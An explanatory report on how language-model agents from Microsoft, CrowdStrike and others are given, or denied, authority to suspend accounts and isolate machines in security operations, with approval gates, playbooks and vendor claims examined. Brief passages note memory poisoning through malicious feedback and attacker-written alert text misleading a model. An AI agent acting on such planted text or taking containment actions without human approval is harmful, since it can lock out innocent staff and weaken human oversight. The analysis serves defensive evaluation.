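# Language-model agents with authority to contain attacks in live security operations, 2024 to 2026

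## How an agent's decision becomes a containment action

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team, together with its tools, that watches an organisation's computers, networks and accounts for attacks and responds to them. Its work starts with alerts, which are notices from software that something looks wrong. Most alerts turn out not to be real attacks. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security*, by Microsoft researchers Freitas and Gharib (2024), analysed customer data in which only about 19 per cent of the cases that security staff had graded were real attacks. Staff called analysts sort through the alerts to find the real attacks and limit them before they spread. Limiting an attack in progress is called containment, and it can mean cutting a computer off from the network, suspending an account or blocking an address.

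Security vendors have spent the past few years adding language models to these tools. The early products answered analysts' questions. Later ones are language-model agents, software in which a language model chooses steps and calls tools to reach a goal. Some security teams now let these agents contain attacks. A wrong suspension locks somebody out of their work, which is more serious than the time an analyst loses to a wrong answer. An organisation that lets an agent cause a containment action without a person approving that particular action has given it containment authority. Vendors describe products with and without this authority in nearly the same words.

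### A stolen password, from alert to suspension

For example, an attacker might sign in at 2:10 a.m. with a password that a finance employee typed into a fake login page. The organisation's identity system, which checks passwords and controls who may open what, records a sign-in from a country where the employee has never worked, and a detection rule raises an alert. Some minutes later, someone uses the same account to copy files from a server. This triggers a second alert from the endpoint tool, software on every laptop and server that records what programs do and can disconnect the machine. Because both alerts involve the same account, software that pools records from many security products joins them into a single incident.

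An agent picks up the incident. It pulls the employee's recent sign-ins, looks up the foreign address in a database of known attackers and reads the list of programs that ran on the server, using each result to choose the next query. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes agents from fixed workflows by this cycle of gathering context, acting and observing the outcome. The agent then reaches a verdict on the alert, in this case that the activity is malicious. It has not yet done anything that affects the attacker or the employee.

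An agent acts on its verdict by sending commands to systems that can enforce it. Microsoft's *What is agentic AI in cybersecurity?* explains that agents connect to identity systems, endpoint tools and ticketing software through programming interfaces. In this case, one command suspends the account in the identity system. Another revokes its open sessions, because in many systems a session the attacker has already opened can stay active for a while after the account is suspended or its password is changed. The endpoint tool might also isolate the server, and the firewall might block the foreign address. Microsoft's guide to investigating threats with its assistant suggests much the same actions for common attacks, but cautions that analysts should still validate high-impact ones. Many teams write such a sequence down in advance as a playbook, a response procedure that software runs in fixed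 steps.

Account containment made up about two thirds of recorded actions on average across the regions in Freitas and Gharib's data, and 86 to 88 per cent in the four busiest regions. Most of the remaining actions isolated a device. Disabling an account is not always classed as containment, however. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US standards institute NIST, defines containment as preventing an incident from expanding, but lists disabling breached accounts under the later stage of eradication. Under either label, suspending an account prevents both the attacker and the employee from signing in again.

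### Four arrangements

Between the verdict and the suspension, an organisation can arrange things in four ways.

| Arrangement | What happens once the agent has concluded "malicious" | What releases the suspension | Does the agent have containment authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | The agent advises suspending the account; an analyst opens the identity system and does it | The analyst | No |
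| Prepared action | The agent fills in the command and holds it until an analyst approves | The analyst | No |
| Verdict-triggered playbook | The agent records its verdict, and a playbook set to run on that verdict suspends the account | The agent's verdict | Yes |
| Direct tool call | The agent sends the suspension command itself | The agent | Yes |

If nobody is on shift, the account stays open whether the agent has recommended an action or prepared one. Preparing the command saves the analyst from searching for the right screen, but the case still waits at an approval gate, where a person or a fixed policy must allow the proposed action.

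Claims about verdict-triggered playbooks can mislead, because a vendor can truthfully say that its agent only classifies alerts and that ordinary automation does the rest. If changing only the verdict from "harmless" to "malicious" gets an account suspended without human review, then the agent's judgement caused the suspension. The engineer who wrote the playbook months earlier approved that kind of suspension in general but did not review the particular case.

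The playbook does change the action scope, which is the list of actions an agent may take and the systems and accounts it may take them on. If an agent's verdict triggers a suspend-and-notify playbook, about the worst the agent can do by that route is get the wrong person suspended. An agent that calls tools directly can pick any action and any target within its permissions. A playbook therefore usually gives the agent less authority, though it may not be much less if the playbook is badly designed and accepts whatever account name the agent supplies.

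An agent can have containment authority even when a fixed policy limits its actions or a person can veto them. A policy that forbids suspending administrators narrows the agent's authority, but the agent still has it if the policy allows it to suspend ordinary accounts without human review. The agent also has containment authority if a suspension proceeds unless somebody objects within ten minutes, because a lack of objection at night does not mean that anyone approved the suspension.

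Numbered autonomy levels can blur this distinction. On the five-level scale in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a person approves each action at level 2, while at level 3 the machine acts within preset limits and a person can veto or halt it. Both the triggered playbook and the direct tool call would be at level 3. In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), the third level, at which "failures become actions rather than advice", includes both actions that await human approval and reversible actions that proceed without it. A vendor's claim of "level 3" therefore tells a buyer very little unless the buyer knows which scale the vendor is using.

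Closing an alert or marking an incident resolved differs from containment because it changes a record inside the SOC without cutting off an account or taking a machine offline. Some agents have full authority over verdicts. Microsoft's *Security Alert Triage Agent* sorts alerts into malicious activity and false alarms without step-by-step human input, and CrowdStrike (2025) released Charlotte AI Detection Triage for the same job under "bounded autonomy", meaning limits that the customer sets. Nelson and colleagues treat triage and containment as separate steps. Ghanem allows agents to rank alerts at his highest level of autonomy because ranking changes nothing in the environment, but he allows them to isolate a production machine without approval only where the organisation has tested automatic restoration.

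Closing alerts is still risky, because a wrong closure leaves the attacker inside, and published error rates can hide how often this happens. In one region's offline test, Freitas and Gharib's triage model (a conventional one, not a language model) put 220 of 1,149 real attacks, or 19 per cent, into one of the two harmless categories. They describe such errors as rare, at 2.4 per cent, because they divide by all incidents. An organisation can have reason to worry about these errors even if it has granted no containment authority. It grants that authority when someone sets a playbook to run on the agent's verdicts, which may involve no change to the agent.

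### Containment without a language model

Security tools were containing attacks automatically long before 2024. Freitas and Gharib cite a rule-based system from 2005 that responded to intrusions in an e-commerce environment, and well before the first language-model assistants, a security team could set its endpoint tool to isolate a laptop whenever a particular detection fired. NIST's guidance treats automatic containment as ordinary practice. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider configuring their security products to quarantine malware or move a compromised machine to an isolated network, while still letting staff act manually.

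These older systems differ in how they trigger a response. A rule fires when preset conditions are met. A conventional machine-learning model scores each case, and the response runs when the score passes a threshold. Unlike either of these, a language-model agent decides what evidence to fetch next, and it reads free text such as emails and file names, some of which an attacker may have written. The claim "our AI isolates infected devices automatically" could therefore have been true in 2023 of a product with no language model in the containment path, and evidence about how well such a product behaved does not carry over to an agent.

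Microsoft's first assistant shows how hard it can be to tell from outside whether a language model chose a containment action. Four of the five skills it had at launch used language models. The fifth, called guided response, suggested containment and ran on random forests, an older technique in which many decision trees vote. Every 15 minutes the system turned new alerts into numbers, and a model chose one of three actions for each: contain the user, isolate the machine or stop the virtual machine. The system dropped suggestions below a confidence cut-off, then used rules based on expert knowledge to identify which user or machine the action applied to.

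Freitas and Gharib report 99 per cent precision for these suggestions. They also write that full automation is often impractical because it demands very high confidence, such as 99 per cent. The reported precision does not establish that the system meets that standard, because they trained the action model only on alerts where an analyst had already taken one of the three actions. The score mostly reflects how well the model matched the analyst's choice of action. Deciding whether to act at all is harder, and analysts had taken no action on most alerts.

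### The assistants of 2024

Four large vendors released language-model assistants for security teams in 2024, and their documents from that period describe a person approving containment actions before they are carried out.

CrowdStrike, which sells endpoint security, came first. In February, CrowdStrike (2024) announced that Charlotte AI was generally available, meaning released for ordinary production use rather than as a preview. Analysts could ask questions in plain language and "take rapid action through workflow automation", though that phrase does not specify who starts the workflow. According to CrowdStrike's data sheet, *Charlotte AI*, the product could turn a question into a script for use on a customer's machines, and analysts were to "review and authorize all actions or scripts".

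Microsoft followed on 1 April with Copilot for Security, since renamed Security Copilot. The launch post, *Microsoft Copilot for Security* (RaniLofstrom, 2024), listed its main tasks as summarising incidents, assessing their impact, explaining attackers' scripts and guiding the response. A preview feature closely fitted the stolen-password case. According to Microsoft's release announcement, it summarised why a user's account looked risky and advised on how to resolve the risk. The results Microsoft published at launch measured analysts' performance, which suited a product that assists them. Experienced analysts were 22 per cent faster and 7 per cent more accurate with the assistant.

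In the product, guided response appeared as a column of cards beside the incident. In its 2024 documentation, Microsoft told analysts to review each card and then select the action on it, so the cards were prepared actions more than advice. For a suspicious sign-in, the assistant could also draft a message asking the employee about it. Some cards listed actions that older automation, including Microsoft's automatic attack disruption, had already taken. An analyst could therefore open the assistant and find that this automation, rather than a language-model agent, had already partly contained the attack.

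Google's release in May was similar. *Introducing Google Security Operations* (Corde, 2024) announced a generally available assistant that answered questions, summarised events and recommended actions, and a preview feature that helped staff build playbooks. A model that drafts a playbook influences later responses, but the finished playbook runs in fixed steps whether a person or a model wrote it.

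Palo Alto Networks made its Cortex Copilot generally available in October. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Cortex Copilot capabilities* (2024), a page the company has since updated, the assistant always asks the user to approve an action before executing it, and it offers only actions that the user's own access rights allow. Blum (2024), in *Cortex Copilot*, wrote that nearly half of the trial users "trusted their Copilot to take security actions on their behalf", but these users were approving actions the assistant had prepared rather than delegating authority to it.

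In March 2025, Axios' *Microsoft injects AI agents into security tools* reported that Microsoft was about to release eleven agents in preview, and that only a small group of established vendors had agents able to act autonomously. Vasu Jakkal, a corporate vice-president of security at Microsoft, told Axios that the earlier Copilot "was more like question-answer" and that customers had asked for a way to "one-click and get that done". With one click, a person still approves the action. Later in 2025, Microsoft also described guided response as one-click actions for triage, containment, investigation and remediation.

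### Questions to ask of a claimed deployment

According to *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a paper on one such agent, security chiefs deciding whether to authorise an agent tend to raise five concerns: the consequences of false alarms, whether the team can reverse an action, how to test containment safely, auditing, and when a person must step in.

1. Which of the four arrangements is it? "Autonomous response" and "acts on your behalf" fit all of them. Ask what would have happened if nobody had been at a desk.
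2. Which actions can the agent cause? Microsoft's explainer gives isolating a device, opening a ticket and escalating an alert as examples of an agent acting, and only the first of these contains anything.
3. On which assets? Suspending a trainee's account and suspending the account that runs payroll are the same command.
4. What gate does the action pass, and what happens when no one answers? Choosing a gate for each action is a subject of its own, but a vendor or operator should at least be able to say whether a person, a policy or a countdown stands there.
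5. Under whose identity does the agent act? Microsoft's 2025 agents could run under their own username or as an extension of a human account. The choice affects what the agent can reach, and whose name an investigator later finds in the log.
6. Is the feature in preview or generally available? Google's 2024 announcement had one of each, and a press summary can easily merge them.
7. Which named operator runs it? The operator is the organisation in whose security operations the agent works, as distinct from the vendor that sells it. Outsiders can put follow-up questions to a named hospital or bank, which they cannot do with "a large financial customer".
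8. How many containment actions has the agent taken, over what period, and how many did staff reverse? Accuracy figures do not answer this. CrowdStrike's claim of over 98 per cent for its triage agent, for instance, concerns verdicts. A low count of reversals also needs a second look, because it can mean that the agent was right or that nobody went back to check.

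## What Microsoft's security agents may do

Microsoft announced its first Security Copilot agents in March 2025. Of the six it built itself, three sorted alerts and the others prepared patches, briefings and changes to sign-in rules for staff to use. By November 2026 the company was selling a larger system, Microsoft Perception, and advertising agents that could contain a threat. Throughout this period, Microsoft's security tools also disabled accounts automatically, using older features that are easy to mistake for agents.

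### The six agents of March 2025

An undated Microsoft FAQ on responsible use explains what each of the original six agents may change. It covers only those six and still describes them as a public preview. Microsoft had added a dozen more by November 2025, so the FAQ is better evidence of what the first release could do than of what the products do now.

| Agent | What it works on | What it may do |
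|---|---|---|
| Phishing Triage | Suspicious emails that staff report | Add information to the incident and resolve it |
| Alert Triage for Data Loss Prevention | Alerts about sensitive data leaving the organisation | Add information to the alert and resolve it |
| Alert Triage for Insider Risk Management | Alerts about possible misuse of data by staff | Add information to the alert and resolve it |
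| Vulnerability Remediation | Published software flaws | Assemble a patching group, but not apply the patches |
| Threat Intelligence Briefing | Research on current threats | Send a weekly briefing |
| Conditional Access Policy Drift | Sign-in rules that no longer match the organisation's users | Build a policy change |

The three triage agents can act autonomously, but only on alerts. Suppose the finance employee whose password was stolen reports the email that led to the fake login page. The phishing agent examines the email's text and images and decides whether it is malicious. As Microsoft (2025) described it that November, the agent resolves false alarms and passes malicious cases to a person. In either case, the agent does not disable the employee's account or end the attacker's session.

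Microsoft also writes in the FAQ that none of the six agents "takes action that can't be undone", and gives the triage agents' status changes as an example. But staff can undo a suspension too, so reversibility does not separate alert handling from containment. It is also a poor guide to harm for buyers. If the agent closes the employee's report at 2:15 a.m. and an analyst reopens it at nine, the record is restored, but the attacker has had nearly seven hours of access.

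A customer could still give a triage agent containment authority by setting a playbook to run on its verdicts. However, Microsoft advises customers to treat the agents as prerelease software and review their decisions before acting on the outputs. This review is harder for triage than for a draft policy, because the triage agent may have closed the alert before anyone looks.

It is also unclear how much a language model directs each of the six. Some agents follow code their developer wrote, while others follow a mixture of code and instructions to a language model, and Microsoft does not say in the FAQ which agents do which.

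### Identity, permissions and memory

A customer's administrator installs each agent, gives it an identity and sets its permissions. The agent can have a managed identity, which belongs to the software, or run as a "captured user", with the access of a particular person's account. An administrator who captures a senior engineer's account may give the agent far more access than it needs. The main way to limit an agent's access is role-based access control, which ties permissions to a job role. Customers can also restrict which data the two agents in Purview, Microsoft's data-security product, may process.

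Feedback changes how an agent decides. In Microsoft's example, an analyst tells the phishing agent that emails from hrtools.com come from a training supplier, and that it should not flag them unless the link leads to malware. The agent stores this in its memory and applies it to later cases, so one analyst's remark becomes a standing exception for a whole domain. If an attacker took over the supplier's email, the exception as worded would also cover a link to a fake login page, which can steal a password without malware.

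Microsoft acknowledges that a malicious or mistaken update could poison the agent's memory. As a safeguard, the administrator decides who may give feedback and can view, edit and delete what the agent has stored. But in the product described in the FAQ, the agent does not report how it has interpreted feedback, and the interface does not warn anyone when two pieces conflict, so somebody has to read through the stored feedback regularly.

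The published record of an agent's steps was also limited: for each step, users could see only the skill's name, whether it had finished, how long it took and when it ran. Microsoft suggested that they infer a step's purpose from the skill's name. By March 2026 the company was promising more. *Security Copilot in Defender* (cristinadagamah, 2026) describes triage verdicts that come with a written explanation of each step and a visual decision graph. These are much more useful than a list of skill names to an analyst deciding whether to trust a verdict.

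The six agents had no containment actions, so none of these controls is an approval step for containment. An organisation that connects the agents' verdicts to a playbook has to add that step itself.

### Automatic attack disruption

Microsoft Defender, a suite for detecting and stopping attacks, can suspend the finance employee's account overnight without a language-model agent. Its automatic attack disruption feature, which Microsoft dates to 2023, isolates devices, disables compromised accounts and blocks malicious addresses during an attack. Microsoft calls these "policy-bound actions".

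Microsoft's undated documentation describes the limits on device isolation, which it labels a preview. Defender isolates a device when its analysis of the incident shows with high confidence that an attacker is using the device as a foothold. It blocks most network traffic but keeps the connections that security staff need to investigate and repair the machine. The isolation is temporary and applies only to devices involved in the incident.

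No person approves each action that attack disruption takes, so it would be containment authority if a language-model agent made the decision. Microsoft's November 2025 announcement listed attack disruption separately from the new agents, under the heading "Autonomous Defense at Platform Scale". Microsoft has also published a case study of QNET, a direct-selling company with a small security team that runs Defender with attack disruption switched on. QNET's experience is evidence about attack disruption, and does not show that a company has let a language-model agent isolate its machines.

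The automatic system has grown alongside the agents. In November 2025 Microsoft extended it to data from Amazon's cloud, the email-security company Proofpoint and the identity provider Okta. It also added predictive shielding, which starts after Defender first contains an attack. The software predicts where the attacker might go next and tightens settings there, for example by disabling a start-up mode that attackers can use to bypass security software. Microsoft credits this to a combination of "graph insights, AI, and threat intelligence". The announcement does not call predictive shielding an agent, although that description could suggest one.

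Defender's automated investigation and response is even easier to confuse with an agent because it also reaches verdicts, classing evidence as malicious, suspicious or free of threats. It can then quarantine a file, stop a process or isolate a device. Microsoft says these actions run automatically or wait for an analyst's approval, depending on how the customer has configured the feature. The statement "Defender investigated the alert and isolated the laptop" may therefore be complete and accurate even if no Security Copilot agent took part. Identifying the component that issued the command shows whether one did.

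### More agents, November 2025 to March 2026

Microsoft announced twelve more agents of its own, all in preview, in *Agents built into your workflow* (18 November 2025). It also began including Security Copilot in Microsoft 365 E5, a subscription that many large organisations already pay for. An organisation could then have Microsoft's security agents without separately deciding to buy them, so saying that it used them became weaker evidence that it had delegated authority to them.

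Microsoft described four agents for Defender that month. One triaged phishing reports, one answered analysts' questions by searching security data, one looked for attacks that existing alerts had missed, and one wrote threat briefings. None of these jobs includes containment. Microsoft's undated guide to deploying agents in Defender lists much the same tasks: triage, investigation, threat hunting and threat intelligence.

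It is less clear whether the agents for Entra, Microsoft's identity system, have authority to contain attacks. Microsoft wrote in *Agents built into your workflow* that they could help administrators by "proactively remediating risky users". This can mean blocking an account or forcing a new password, and either could shut out an attacker. Microsoft did not specify in the announcement which action the agents take or whether an administrator must approve it first. Of the agents announced that month, these were the most likely to act on an account during an attack. A buyer would need to check the approval step in the product to know whether they can do so on their own authority.

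Around the same time, Microsoft wrote that another Entra agent, the Conditional Access Optimization Agent, could deploy new sign-in policies in pilot mode and plan a gradual rollout. This appears to be a later version of the agent that the FAQ calls Conditional Access Policy Drift. The FAQ mentions only that agent's ability to build a policy change, which is a good reason not to rely on the FAQ for current permissions. A sign-in policy sets conditions for future sign-ins and does not respond to an attack in progress, so deploying one is not containment, though a badly drawn policy can still lock people out.

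In March 2026 Microsoft renamed the triage agent the Security Alert Triage Agent and extended it to identity and cloud alerts in public preview. The cristinadagamah post lists three kinds of identity alert: password spraying, in which an attacker tries common passwords on many accounts; suspicious inbox rules; and accounts that an attacker may have taken over after spraying. The agent could now conclude that an attacker probably controlled an account. Microsoft described its output as a verdict with reasons, and did not describe it suspending the account. A second new agent, the Security Analyst Agent, searched up to about 100 megabytes of security data and returned findings with evidence.

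The performance figures from this period also concern triage. In one November 2025 post, Microsoft said the phishing agent helped analysts detect malicious emails up to 550 per cent faster. In another, it said they caught up to 6.5 times more malicious emails. Since 6.5 times as many is an increase of 550 per cent, both figures may well describe the same result, once as speed and once as a count. Neither measures whether an agent can choose the right account to suspend.

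Microsoft also made it easier for customers to use agents in automated workflows. In March 2026, it announced a connector for Logic Apps, its workflow-building tool, that can call agents built by partners or customers. The company suggested using the connector for triage, threat intelligence and policy checks. But a workflow can also get a verdict from an agent and then disable an account, and the customer decides whether a person must approve that step. By November 2025, customers had already built more than 370 agents of their own, which Microsoft's assurances about its six original agents do not cover.

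### Perception and its approval gate

Microsoft announced Project Perception on 27 July 2026. Futurum Group's *Microsoft’s Project Perception Bets on Agents That Act, Not Just Alert* describes three classes of agent. Red agents look for weaknesses and ways in, blue agents investigate, and green agents take corrective action. A person must approve consequential actions.

Forrester's *Microsoft’s Project Perception Announcement And How To Implement It Right* describes early demonstrations devoted entirely to hardening web applications. Green agents wrote possible fixes and opened pull requests, which are proposals to change a program's code. Such fixes make a future attack harder, but they do not cut off an attacker who is already inside.

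The preview opened on 3 August. Later that month, the United Nations University (UNU) reviewed the published controls in *Project Perception Is in Public Preview. Now Comes the Evidence Test* (2026). Each agent had its own identity and permissions, and a session record kept its activity, its recommendations and any human intervention. A user could approve or reject a recommendation, suggest an alternative or stop the session. UNU wrote that high-impact actions "can require" explicit approval, which sounds more like a setting than a fixed rule. It suggested that buyers ask whether customers can customise approval policies. It also noted that Microsoft had not yet published a record of how the controls behave when an agent is wrong or an attacker has manipulated it.

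On 17 November, Microsoft (2026) renamed the system Microsoft Perception and announced its general availability. *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that four blue agents and the Recon Agent became generally available, while integrations stayed in preview. The generally available agents it lists do not include any green agents, which Microsoft assigns to fixing problems.

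The Attack Investigation Agent is the most relevant of Perception's agents to a live attack. It reconstructs what the attacker did, identifies what was compromised and recommends a response, "such as containing an account or isolating a device". In the stolen-password case, it would advise suspending the employee's account. TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, and Insight Enterprises, a technology firm, tried the agent during the preview. Microsoft's *How TÜV SÜD and Insight Enterprises are using Project Perception* (2026) reports that the security teams still decided how to respond.

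Customers can set the triage and investigation agents to start automatically, before an analyst opens the alert. This automates the investigation, but someone still has to carry out any suspension the agent recommends. Microsoft's use of the word "playbook" makes this less clear, because in the older sense a playbook runs fixed response steps. A playbook in Perception coordinates agents towards a goal and gives staff results to review, so it can run automatically without containing an attack.

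Microsoft's own argument for speed weakens the case for this arrangement. In the November announcement, Microsoft says a phishing campaign took about fourteen days a year earlier, while similar recent activity took 85 minutes and grew from 10 targeted users to 3,000. A fast investigation would be little help against the second campaign if the recommendation then waited until Monday morning for an analyst.

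On its current product page, Microsoft describes agents that can do more than recommend a response. They can carry it out themselves through "actuators", for example by "containing a threat". The page uses the name Microsoft Perception, so it probably dates from November 2026 or later. The system asks for approval before "critical actions", gives agents the least access they need and logs everything they do. The page is inconsistent about green agents, which "remediate and harden" in one place but recommend actions in the FAQ.

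As of early December 2026, Microsoft advertises agents that can carry out containment, in a product that is generally available at least in part. Whether they have containment authority depends on which actions count as critical, a term the product page does not define. If isolating a laptop is critical, the agent prepares the action and a person approves it; otherwise, the agent can isolate the laptop by itself. A buyer can ask Microsoft which actions need approval and who can change that list, then test the answer on a spare machine.

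Vulnerability shielding, another feature from November 2026, does act without waiting for approval. It protects systems that have a known flaw until staff can install a patch. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) describes it as an "AI-based capability" that uses threat intelligence and information about the customer's environment to choose the narrowest protection that will work. During an attack, it autonomously applies controls to cut off new routes for the attacker. Press coverage listed it alongside Perception's agents, but Microsoft announced it as part of Defender and did not say whether a language model chooses the protection. It is in preview and on by default, so some customers may be running it without having decided to.

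## What CrowdStrike's agents may do

CrowdStrike is clearer than Microsoft about what its agents do by default. It writes on its product page that Charlotte AI, its family of security agents, "does not take automated response actions by default". The ready-made agents produce information, summaries and recommendations. For them to do more, an authorised member of the customer's security team has to configure it, and can either let an action run by itself or require a person to approve it first. Two organisations with the same subscription may therefore have delegated very different amounts of authority, and an outsider who knows only that a company uses Charlotte AI cannot tell whether it has delegated any.

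### From verdict to isolated machine

The first step is Charlotte AI Detection Triage, which CrowdStrike released in February 2025 (CrowdStrike, 2025). It labels each new endpoint alert a true or false positive, assigns it a priority, and recommends an action. The current version also gives a confidence score and an explanation. None of this affects the machine that raised the alert.

The second step happens in Falcon Fusion, CrowdStrike's tool for building and running playbooks, which it calls workflows. In the February post, CrowdStrike said a workflow could respond to the triage result by, for example, containing a system or adding the agent's summary to a ticket. According to CrowdStrike's developer guide *Fusion SOAR*, a workflow has a trigger that starts it, conditions that determine which branch it follows, and actions. It can also send commands to other companies' products.

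In the stolen-password case, a customer could write a workflow for the alert about files copied from the server. The workflow isolates the server if the verdict is "true positive", the confidence score is above 95 per cent, and the server is not on a list of critical machines. Otherwise it opens a ticket. This verdict-triggered playbook gives containment authority to an agent sold only for triage.

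The customer's engineers choose the conditions and can add an approval step anywhere in the workflow. CrowdStrike (2023) introduced this step, called Request Human Input, nearly two years before the triage agent. The company added it because many security teams were reluctant to automate responses that might interrupt the business over a false alarm.

In CrowdStrike's worked example, a chief information officer does not want executives' devices isolated automatically. The security team tags those devices "VIP" and adds a condition to the workflow that checks for the tag. When an alert involves a tagged device, the workflow pauses and sends an approver the details, for example in Slack. The approver can approve the isolation, decline it, or escalate the decision to a more senior analyst, who has less time to respond and can only approve or decline. If either approves, the workflow isolates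 the device. Fusion records the answer in its execution log. The workflow isolates untagged devices without this review.

The example gives the approver 50 minutes, which now looks far too long. CrowdStrike (2026) reports an average breakout time, the time an attacker takes to move from the first compromised machine to another, of 29 minutes, with the fastest case at 27 seconds. An attacker of average speed would have moved from the executive's laptop to another machine at least 20 minutes before the deadline. The example also does not specify what the workflow does if nobody answers. The attacker keeps access to the laptop if the workflow stops, but if it isolates the laptop anyway, the agent can contain executives' devices without approval too.

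Customers can test a workflow before switching it on. CrowdStrike's *How to Scale SOC Automation with Falcon Fusion SOAR* describes a test mode in which analysts check the conditions and inspect the data at each step. This would catch a condition that points to the wrong list of machines, but it would not show how often the agent's verdicts are wrong. Customers can learn that only by comparing the verdicts with analysts' decisions on real alerts.

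The same guide suggests starting with one familiar process, such as forcing a password reset on a compromised account. Letting an agent reset the finance employee's password would give it only modest authority at first, though the reset might not end the attacker's open session.

### What the product names cover

CrowdStrike has since added several products with similar names, and the names are a poor guide to which of them can contain an attack.

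| Product | What it does | How it could lead to containment |
|---|---|---|
| Detection Triage | Gives a verdict on an alert | A customer's workflow acts on the verdict |
| Agentic Response | Asks and answers investigative questions | An analyst acts on the findings |
| Agentic Workflows | Puts a language model inside a Fusion workflow | The model decides, and the workflow carries out the action |
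| AgentWorks | Lets customers build their own agents | The agent uses a containment tool the customer has given it |
| Charlotte Agentic SOAR | Coordinates agents and workflows | The customer chooses which actions run without approval |

Agentic Response is the most misleading of these names, because the product appears to investigate and leave containment to a person or a workflow. CrowdStrike (2025) announced it that April as a tool that generates and answers the questions an experienced analyst would ask, such as how the attacker got in and which machines they reached next. The analyst can ask for further rounds before closing or escalating the alert. CrowdStrike's data sheet summarizes the product as "Asks and answers questions with expert judgment". Neither document lists an action that Agentic Response can take on a device or an account. CrowdStrike does claim in the April post that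 Charlotte AI's newest capabilities execute actions, but the claim covers Agentic Response and Agentic Workflows together, and CrowdStrike describes how to execute actions only for the workflows.

Agentic Workflows can give a language model a larger role than triage does. The customer picks a model, writes its instructions and chooses the data it may use. In CrowdStrike's example, a workflow takes the triage result and determines "whether a device should be contained based on company policies". It then drafts messages about the incident for executives and technical staff.

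In the earlier workflow, an engineer wrote the containment rule, and the same verdict and score always led to the same branch. In this one, a model interprets the rule. It can apply a policy such as "do not isolate machines that finance needs to close the month" as written, whereas an engineer would have to turn that into tags and dates. But the model can also misread the policy or be misled by text that an attacker has placed in the alert. A cautious customer could let the model make the recommendation but keep the list of machines it must never isolate in a fixed condition that the model cannot reinterpret.

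CrowdStrike's *Stopping Cloud Breaches at Machine Speed* gives an example of triage, Agentic Response and Agentic Workflows working together on an attack by LABYRINTH CHOLLIMA, a group CrowdStrike links to North Korea. Triage gives a verdict and Agentic Response investigates. CrowdStrike writes only that the workflow then takes "scalable action across cloud environments", without naming the action or saying who approves it. One of the screenshots comes from a test. The post helps explain the design, but it does not document an agent containing a live attack.

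### Agents that customers build

AgentWorks lets a customer build an agent by describing its job in plain language. The customer also supplies reference files, assigns the tools the agent may use, sets the conditions that start it, and marks which actions need approval. An agent with a device-isolation tool and no approval requirement could isolate a machine by calling the tool directly, so it would have more authority than the triage agent.

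In November 2025, CrowdStrike announced Charlotte Agentic SOAR to coordinate its own agents, customers' agents and those of other companies (CrowdStrike, 2025). SOAR stands for security orchestration, automation and response, which is software that runs playbooks. By March 2026, according to Futurum Group's *CrowdStrike Deepens Agentic SOC Strategy Across Partners, Services, and Devices*, customers and partners could build agents on models from Anthropic, NVIDIA and OpenAI. CrowdStrike was also connecting Charlotte AI to IBM's security agents to coordinate investigation and containment.

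At its annual conference, Fal.Con, in September 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) explained more plainly than before how customers choose the agents' authority. They set the autonomy of each workflow, from human approval to "fully autonomous execution". CrowdStrike also presented investigations in which several agents examine a case together, deliver a verdict and prepare "staged response actions", leaving the decision to the analyst.

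In its post of 2 September, CrowdStrike listed the joint investigations and the new workspace for building agents and workflows as public previews, and the connections that let outside agents use its tools as generally available. It revised the post on 18 September because the availability of some features had changed, so a buyer would need to check the current label on each one. The outside connections also matter for accountability, because if an outside agent can reach the device isolation tool, CrowdStrike's console might carry out a containment decision made by software that CrowdStrike neither built nor tested.

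### What the bounds consist of

CrowdStrike calls its approach bounded autonomy, which the data sheet defines as users deciding "what gets automated, when, and under what conditions". In the April 2025 post, the company also promises actions "without risk of overreach". The definition doesn't support that promise, because a customer could set limits that let a workflow isolate any machine, including the payroll server, after any malicious verdict. Bounded autonomy means that the customer chooses the limits, so a buyer has to check what those limits allow.

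Some of the limits on CrowdStrike's agents come from job roles. Charlotte AI follows the access controls in Falcon, CrowdStrike's security platform, so what an agent can see and do depends on the permissions attached to its role. As with Microsoft's captured users, a broader role lets an agent see and do more.

CrowdStrike provides audit logs and a trace of each agent's steps, and it keeps earlier versions of an agent so that a customer can return to one. Rolling back restores the agent's old configuration but does not reconnect machines that the newer version isolated. Fusion keeps its execution logs for at most 90 days by default, so an organisation investigating why a workflow isolated a server longer ago than that would need to have saved the log elsewhere.

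CrowdStrike also lets customers cap the AI credits that each agent and workflow may use, and analysts can stop an agent mid-task. A credit cap mainly controls cost. It may halt an agent stuck in a long investigation, but an agent can do a lot of damage using few credits, since isolating a machine takes one command.

Fusion's technical limits are not designed to prevent this kind of damage either. They let a workflow repeat a step up to 100,000 times, which helps when updating a large fleet of laptops but is risky if the step isolates machines. CrowdStrike lists no limit on how many machines a workflow may isolate in an hour. A customer who wants one should ask whether the product can enforce it and, if not, build it into the workflow.

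### Forty hours a week

CrowdStrike's best-known figure for Detection Triage is that it saves customers more than 40 hours of work a week on average. The company calculated this itself by multiplying the average number of alerts the agent triaged by five minutes, which is how long analysts at Falcon Complete, its managed security service, estimated one alert takes. Forty hours is therefore equivalent to 480 alerts a week. The calculation does not subtract the time customers spend checking the agent's verdicts, and a customer with fewer alerts or faster analysts would save less.

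The figure does not depend on containment either. If the agent triaged 480 false alarms and no workflow isolated anything, CrowdStrike's method would give 40 hours. It would give the same result if workflows acting on those verdicts had taken ten healthy servers offline and the customer's staff had spent much of the week repairing the damage.

The accompanying claim of over 98 per cent accuracy is more relevant, because a workflow may act on the verdict. It measures how often the agent agrees with Falcon Complete's analysts, and CrowdStrike trained the agent on their decisions. Agreement with experienced analysts is useful, but the agent can repeat their mistakes. At 98 per cent agreement, 480 alerts a week would produce nearly ten disagreements. A buyer needs to know how many of these are false alarms that the agent called attacks, because a workflow could then isolate a healthy machine.

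### SafeMind and Blue Solano

At Fal.Con 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) introduced SafeMind, which consists of two security models and their harnesses, the software that runs them. Red Tempest looks for ways to attack an organisation, and Blue Solano closes them. CrowdStrike built both models on NVIDIA's open Nemotron models.

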